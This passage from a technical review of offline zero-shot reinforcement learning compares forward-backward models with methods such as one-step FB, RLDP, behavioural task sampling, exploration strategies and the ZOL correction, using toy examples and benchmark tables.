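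A user with only recorded data can't choose τ or decide when to stop training this way, because comparing the options requires running the policies. Jeen and colleagues tested their models every 20,000 steps and reported the scores from the step with the best overall result. All their methods benefited from this choice, so it probably affects the comparison between methods less than it affects the absolute scores.

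### Why pessimism can improve decisions

The theory of pessimism starts from a choice between several actions with uncertain values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers an agent that computes a lower bound for each action's value and picks the action with the highest bound. If the bounds are valid, the argument takes three steps:

1. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound.
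2. That bound is at least as high as the lower bound of the truly best action.
3. The agent therefore loses at most the difference between the best action's true value and its lower bound.

Only uncertainty about the best action matters. The agent can know almost nothing about the other actions, because a wide range of possible values gives them a low lower bound. In the four-state example, with rewards between 0 and 1, "jump" could be worth anything from 0 to 10, so its lower bound is 0. The agent can tell from the data that turning right is worth 10, so it turns right and loses nothing.

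The same reasoning extends to whole policies. A pessimistic agent can do about as well as any policy that the data covers well, whereas guarantees without pessimism need data that covers every policy under consideration. Pessimism does not help when the data covers the best policy poorly. If the recorded agent had never turned right, the pessimistic agent would turn left and earn 5, even if turning right led to R and was worth 10. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) accordingly argues that pessimism may hurt generalisation, and proposes a method without uncertainty penalties.

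These guarantees don't carry over directly to the FB penalties. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that set the penalty for each state-action pair by the statistical uncertainty about it. A rare action gets a large penalty at first, which shrinks as more records accumulate. The FB penalties instead compare the model's preferences with the proportions in the data. If "right" was taken on 10% of a million visits to M, its outcome is practically certain, but the penalty still lowers its value.

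### Why the forecast can stay wrong

A lower bound is a deliberately biased prediction. It can lead to a good decision, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast. In an FB model, the bias affects the predicted visits as well as the values.

In the "jump" example, the model predicts (0, 0, 14) visits to M, L and R, while the true visits are (0, 10, 0). The value penalty acts on the inner product with z = (0, 0.5, 1), so in these coordinates it pushes F(M,jump,z) in the direction opposite to z. Subtracting 4z gives (0, −2, 10), with a value of 9. The agent now correctly prefers "right", but the total error in the forecast for "jump" only falls from 24 to 22. The predicted visits to L have also become negative, so for a reward of 1 at L, the estimated value of "jump" goes from 0 to −2, further from the true value of 10.

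The measure penalty would mainly lower the 14 units in R, because that prediction stands out from those for the recorded actions. Reducing it to 9 would make the agent turn right again. The penalty would not move the missing time to L, because nothing in the data suggests that "jump" leads there.

The prediction for (S,go), however, becomes correct. Before the penalty, the model predicted 12.6 units in R, while the agent would have spent 9 in L. Afterwards, π_z turns right and the model correctly predicts 9 units in R. The penalty has changed which policy z stands for, from one that the data does not cover to one that it does, but the model has learned nothing new about "jump". An improvement in average accuracy over the policy family could therefore come entirely from such replacements, which would not improve the forecast for a fixed controller that does jump.

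*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* checked the predictions of models trained on full RND data by computing FᵀB from the starting state-action pairs of episodes to random recorded states. Many predictions were negative, and others were enormous. The measure penalty moved them towards plausible values but left a large bias. Since the data was broad, missing actions are unlikely to be the only cause. The paper also attributes the errors to networks that are too simple and a training loss that does too little to constrain the scale of the predictions.

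Jeen and colleagues had little success with further training, although new experience should in principle correct an estimate that is too low. When they took models trained on 100,000 random walker transitions and continued training them on RND data, the models improved no faster than models that started from scratch. In another experiment, pretrained agents collected new data while attempting a given task, and their performance never rose above its starting level. Jeen and colleagues suggest that FB can't make use of the narrow experience an agent gathers while pursuing one task. A pessimistic agent is also unlikely to try the actions that its model undervalues, so the data it collects may never contain the evidence needed to correct the estimate.

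## Other ways to keep predictions close to the data

The conservative penalties keep the FB loss, which uses next actions that the data may lack, and try to limit the resulting errors. Other methods change what the model predicts, which tasks or data it trains on, or how a user picks a policy after training. These methods have mostly been tested on returns, so any claim about their effect on predicted visits has to rely largely on how each method works.

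### Predicting only the behaviour policy

One-step FB, the simplified model that Zheng and colleagues propose, takes the next action from the recording instead of from π_z. It learns from recorded sequences (s, a, s′, a′) with the loss

½E[(F(s,a)ᵀB(s⁺,a⁺) − γF̄(s′,a′)ᵀB̄(s⁺,a⁺))²] − (1−γ)E[F(s,a)ᵀB(s,a)],

where (s⁺,a⁺) is an independently drawn recorded pair. Since the model covers only the behaviour policy, F does not need z. Every action in the loss is a recorded one, so a wrong guess about "jump" cannot enter the training targets.

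The user still gets a policy for each reward. The task vector is again the reward-weighted average of B, and an actor learns to choose actions with a high F(s,a)ᵀz. With continuous actions, its training objective also includes a bonus for giving the recorded action a high probability. This is a single step of policy improvement, since the actor picks the action that would be best if the behaviour policy chose every later action. The actor can still choose an untried action based on an extrapolated F, and only the bonus discourages this, but the mistake no longer spreads to the predictions for earlier states.

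In the four-state example, the model learns F(S,go) = (1, 8.1, 0.9), counting from the next state. With a reward of 0.5 at L and 1 at R, the agent correctly turns right at M and earns 9 from (S,go). The model's value for that pair is 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.9 = 4.95, which is correct for the behaviour policy but not for the agent. One-step FB thus avoids predicting poorly covered policies. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method's policies may be suboptimal if a task needs several rounds of improvement, as when the agent stopped at S in the earlier case.

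They compared it with FB on ExORL and on OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks:

| Domain | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 |
| Arranging a scene | 6 | 8 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 14 |
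| Arranging a scene, from images | 13 | 16 |

The paper gives its average gain as 24% in one place and as a factor of 1.4 over FB in another. The second figure matches the mean of the ten ratios in the table, but that mean drops to 1.3 without the quadruped. In the six OGBench domains, the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these tasks are hard for one-step FB because a reward at a single goal reduces the task vector to a single B vector.

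They also remark that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so they wrote all the methods from scratch and used the same settings wherever possible. FB's average on the quadruped is 246 in their experiments, 441 in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* and 671 in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. One-step FB's average of 645 is lower than the highest of these scores for ordinary FB. The scores are not strictly comparable because the experiments used different settings, but some of One-step FB's gain on the quadruped may come from settings that suited ordinary FB badly.

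### Learning features without a policy

In FB, a wrong guess about an untried action can distort B as well as F, because both learn from the same targets. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, protect B by learning it separately. Their method, RLDP, trains a feature map φ, which takes the place of B, to predict what comes next in a recording:

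1. Encode a recorded state as a vector φ(s).
2. Use a second network to predict the next state's vector from this vector and the recorded action. Repeat this for up to five steps, always with the recorded actions.
3. Adjust the networks to reduce the squared distance between the predicted vectors and those of the states that actually followed.

A φ that gives every state the same vector would make this loss zero. Even with the usual safeguards against this collapse, Jajoo and colleagues found that the vectors of different states became more alike during training. They therefore add a penalty that keeps E[φφᵀ] close to the identity matrix, much like FB's penalty on B. This stage of training uses no policy, so it involves no actions outside the data.

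The next stage is different. Jajoo and colleagues freeze φ and train F and the actor with the ordinary FB loss, whose target contains F̄(s′,π_z(s′),z). The model therefore still queries untried actions. For narrow data, they hold the actor near the recorded actions by training it to minimise

(π_z(s) − a)² − c·F(s,π_z(s),z)ᵀz,

where a is the recorded action and c rescales the values to an average size of 2.5. They used this imitation term for every method in their D4RL experiments, so that only the features differed. The comparison included proto successor measures and HILP, whose features represent distances to goals. The scores are averages over ten seeds:

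| Dataset | FB | Proto successor measures | HILP | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 52 | 50 | 68 | 86 |
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 33 | 52 | 45 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55 | 15 | 68 | 77 |
| Walker2D, medium | 44 | 56 | 56 | 84 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 60 | 79 | 94 | 104 |
| Average | 49 | 46 | 64 | 74 |

RLDP has the highest score on five of the six datasets. The paper reports a statistically significant gain over FB on all six, but this cannot be right for Hopper's medium data, where the gap is about 1 point and the standard deviations are 7 and 13. On broad RND data, RLDP and FB perform nearly equally, averaging 586 and 576 over 16 tasks.

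In the FB column, FB with the imitation term averages 49 on the four datasets that Jeen and colleagues also used. In their experiments, plain FB averaged 4 on those datasets and FB with the value penalty averaged about 48. The implementations differ, but keeping the actor near recorded actions seems to raise returns on narrow data about as much as the penalty does, without deliberately lowering any prediction.

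Jajoo and colleagues also varied the losses used to learn the features, with four seeds on the medium-expert datasets. "Bellman" is FB's bootstrapped loss, and "orthogonality" is the penalty that keeps the vectors apart:

| Losses for the features | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and orthogonality (RLDP) | 89 | 76 | 101 |
| Bellman and orthogonality (FB) | 55 | 50 | 37 |
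| All three | 89 | 49 | 27 |
| Prediction only | 49 | 55 | 98 |
| Bellman only | 64 | 59 | 89 |
| Orthogonality only | 51 | 56 | 95 |

Adding the Bellman loss to RLDP makes no difference on HalfCheetah, but it lowers the score by a third on Hopper and by almost three quarters on Walker2D. Jajoo and colleagues conclude that Bellman backups hurt the learned policy. Untried actions are probably not the only reason, because on Walker2D the Bellman loss does well alone and fails only when combined with the orthogonality penalty. All the losses had equal weight, so a mismatch in their scales may have contributed. Features trained only to differ from one another (last row) carry no learned information about which state follows which, yet they score 95 on Walker2D. The imitation term probably accounts for most of that score, since half of the recordings come from an expert.

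RLDP's performance guarantee assumes that the data contains every state-action pair that the learned policy or an optimal policy visits. If π_z takes an untried action, the frozen features give no information about where it leads. The imitation term makes such policies rarer, so each z tends to correspond to a policy that the data covers better, as with the penalties. Jajoo and colleagues plot predicted visits only for a grid world in which the data contained every transition, so their evidence from narrow data is limited to returns.

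### Choosing which tasks to practise

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* keeps the loss but changes the task vectors used in training. It takes segments of random length from the recordings and sums each segment's discounted features, Σγᵗφ(s_t). Scaling this sum to unit norm gives the task vector under which the segment scores highest. The method fits a mixture of Gaussians to 10,000 such vectors, and the learner draws z from this mixture instead of uniformly from a sphere.

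The motivation is that a random z may reward differences that no policy can produce. For z drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1, the variance of the returns across policies is, on average,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d,

where the λs are the variances of the policies' accumulated features along d perpendicular directions. If the environment allows only a limited variety of behaviour, this average shrinks as d grows, and good policies become hard to tell from bad ones. Part of the effect is only a matter of scale, because on the sphere of radius √d that FB implementations usually use, the division by d cancels. In the experiments, though, the returns with random task vectors fell sharply as d rose from 50 to 1,000, and the cheetah and walker almost failed at the highest values. With task vectors from the mixture, performance stayed fairly stable.

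The new sampling did better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. One experiment separates the parts of the method:

| Source of the task vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to the stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories work poorly because they combine several behaviours in one vector. The quadruped has trouble recovering from a failure, so a large part of that vector can describe the failure.

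For FB, the experiments kept only the features from B and trained a new policy on them, so they do not directly test the F of a standard model. They also used broad RND data and measured only returns. The method improves the coverage of task vectors, but the next action in the training target still comes from π_z. A recorded stretch that ends in R gives a z that rewards R, the same kind of z for which the model in the earlier example chose "jump". The model can still overestimate another way of reaching R, even when the data includes a path that reached it.

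Rare behaviour may even get less training than before. In the four-state data, nine out of ten episodes end in L, so most task vectors from these recordings favour turning left. The paper acknowledges that achievable but rarely recorded behaviours may be under-represented. Average returns could therefore rise while predictions for the policy that turns right get worse.

### Collecting the missing data

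None of these methods can show what an untried action does. An agent that can still act in the environment, or in a simulator, can try the action, but it has to decide which policies to follow while it collects data.

The simplest way to collect data is to follow the policies of random task vectors. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* found that this produced data with little variety on a simulated four-legged robot. Its alternative, FB-MEBE, estimates the density of the recorded states using only the robot's horizontal velocity or the tilt of its body. It then draws a recorded state s with a weight of roughly 1/density² and follows the policy for z = B(s). The agent explores this way 80% of the time and uses random task vectors otherwise.

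Suppose L and R in the four-state example are regions of equal size, and the agent has spent nine times as long in L as in R. Each record of R then has 81 times the weight of a record of L. There are nine times as many records of L, so the agent chooses R as its goal nine times out of ten.

FB-MEBE had the highest average return on 17 velocity tasks and roughly matched the best alternative on tilting tasks. It did especially well at high speeds and large tilts. The ordinary FB agent's replay data contained few high speeds, so better coverage plausibly explains the gain there. FB-MEBE did worse than the other methods at small tilts, perhaps because the model used more of its capacity for extreme positions.

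In another experiment, the agent still used rare goals to collect data, but the learner drew its training goals uniformly from the recorded states. This made no significant difference on the velocity tasks, so the gain there seems to come from the new data and not from practising rare goals more often. High returns on previously rare behaviour are indirect evidence that the predictions improved, but the experiments did not compare predicted and actual visits. According to the paper, the policies will probably struggle with tasks that need behaviour far outside the collected data. The density weighting also selects only states the agent has already reached, so it would never select R as a goal for an agent that had never been there.

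### Whether disagreement reveals bad predictions

An agent can look for policies with uncertain value estimates instead of looking for rare states. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of F with one shared B. Sharing B prevents the copies' F vectors from differing merely because their coordinates are rotated. Every 100 steps, the agent samples a set of task vectors and follows the policy whose value, F(s,π_z(s),z)ᵀz, varies most between the copies.

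The experiments covered 15 tasks in five environments, with ten seeds. The agent guided by disagreement needed less data than one that followed random task vectors, though the difference was small on the cheetah, and its final performance was similar or better. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing where to collect data, but the main experiments do not compare it with the actual prediction error.

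Low disagreement between copies is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Suppose one copy predicts that the agent will spend 14 units of time in R after "jump" and another predicts 13.8, but the agent actually spends 10 units in L and none in R. Such shared errors are plausible because the copies use the same B and the same data, as the two versions of F do in ordinary training.

Copies can also agree on a value while predicting different visits. For instance, if L and R are equally rewarded, one copy may predict visits to L and another visits to R. Armengol Urpí and colleagues compared disagreement about values with disagreement about visits in a maze model and found only a weak relation (R² = 0.18). Using either kind to guide exploration gave similar performance, but disagreement about visits is more useful for judging where the agent will go.

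High disagreement is more informative than low disagreement, because copies that make very different predictions for the same policy cannot all be right. An exploring agent loses little by following up a false alarm, and the data it collects can correct the model. A user with a fixed dataset cannot correct the model this way, and would have to run policies that the data covers to different degrees to learn whether low disagreement goes with small errors.

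### Staying near human motion

Exploration is much harder for a simulated humanoid whose actions each consist of 69 numbers. FB-CPR, introduced by Tirinzoni and colleagues in 2025, uses recordings of human motion to narrow the search. As Jajoo and colleagues describe it, the agent trains an FB model while acting in the simulator, and trains its actor both to achieve a high value and to stay close to the recordings. A separate discriminator network learns to distinguish the recorded motions from the agent's own. The discriminator also takes z as an input, so different task vectors can correspond to different kinds of movement.

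F still learns from the actor's own next actions, so it predicts the visits of the policy that the agent follows. But this policy no longer maximises F(s,a,z)ᵀz alone, and the optimality theorem for exact FB representations does not cover it. Prediction benefits from better coverage, because the recordings steer the policies towards human-like movement and the agent then tries out those policies and adds the results to its data. However, the family of policies becomes narrower, so a user who wants a forecast for a controller that moves very differently may find no z whose policy resembles it.

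Jajoo and colleagues list FB-CPR's returns on 45 tasks with episodes of 300 steps. The returns range from 2 on a rotation task to 275 on a movement task, with 41 on a headstand. The returns alone do not show whether the low scores come from motions missing in the recordings, wrong predictions or the difficulty of the tasks. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the recordings, because every method in it uses the same motion regularisation and only the features differ.

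This approach needs a large collection of suitable motions. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* says these are not readily available for four-legged robots, and instead uses a reward for smooth movement and feet that don't slide. When the robot explored with random task vectors, adding this reward made its gait more natural but reduced its returns and the variety of its data. The paper suggests that the reward may have favoured standing still. A constraint that keeps policies plausible can therefore stop the agent from collecting the data it lacks.

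### Correcting the choice of policy after training

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* proposes ZOL, which leaves training unchanged and adjusts z, starting from the task vector z_r, to increase an estimate of the return. ZOL computes this estimate by weighting each recorded reward by a density ratio, which is the share of time π_z spends in a state divided by that state's share of the data. The paper defines the ratio over state-action pairs, but the calculation is the same for states.

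An FB model already contains this ratio:

w_z(s) ≈ (1−γ)W_zᵀB(s),

where W_z is the average of F(s₀,π_z(s₀),z) over starting states s₀. For the policy that always turns right, F(S,go,z) = (1, 0, 9), and the ratios are 0.5 for M, 0 for L and 11.25 for R. R makes up 8% of the data, so a reward of 1 there has a weighted average of 0.08 × 11.25 = 0.9. Dividing by 1−γ gives the correct value, 9.

But the ratio contains no new information about the policy's visits. Inserting its formula into the weighted average gives

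E_ρ[w_z(s)r(s)] = (1−γ)W_zᵀE_ρ[r(s)B(s)] = (1−γ)W_zᵀz_r.

This is FB's own value for π_z on the reward r, multiplied by 1−γ. ZOL adds constraints. It makes the ratios positive, rescales them to average 1, and clips extreme ones. It also penalises ratios far from 1 and task vectors far from z_r. These constraints probably matter a great deal, because Farebrother and colleagues found that choosing policies by unconstrained FB values could ruin performance.

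In the "jump" example, the model predicts (1, 0, 12.6) from (S,go), so the ratios average 1.36. Rescaling them to average 1, as the constraints require, lowers the estimated value from 12.6 to 9.3, which is closer to the true value of 4.5 but still higher than the 9 that turning right would earn. The penalty on the ratios is the average of (w−1)², which is 9.8 for this policy, 9.2 for turning right and 0.2 for turning left. A strong penalty would therefore make the agent turn left, even though the data shows that turning right is worth twice as much.

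On 16 ExORL tasks with RND data, ZOL raised FB's average return from 593 to 627 (6%). On OGBench, the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.47. Almost all of that gain came from one puzzle, where success rose from 0 to 0.14, and the averages over the other seven datasets are almost equal. Fewer search steps gave better results. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation, which would happen if a longer search increasingly found policies that the model overestimates. A strong penalty on the ratios also reduced returns.

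When the data lacks an action, the correction cannot recover its effect. The paper sets the ratio to 0 wherever the data has no records. Suppose neither "right" nor R appears in the data. The policy that turns right spends 90% of its time in R, so the true ratios over the recorded states average 0.1. Rescaling them to average 1 treats the policy as if it spent all its time in M instead of 10%, and the estimate leaves out any reward in R.

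If some recorded episodes start in R, the data contains that reward, but the ratio for R then depends on F's prediction of where "right" leads, which cannot be checked against the data. ZOL can steer a user towards a policy that the data covers better. For tasks that require sustained behaviour outside the data, the paper says the correction can only trade caution against performance.
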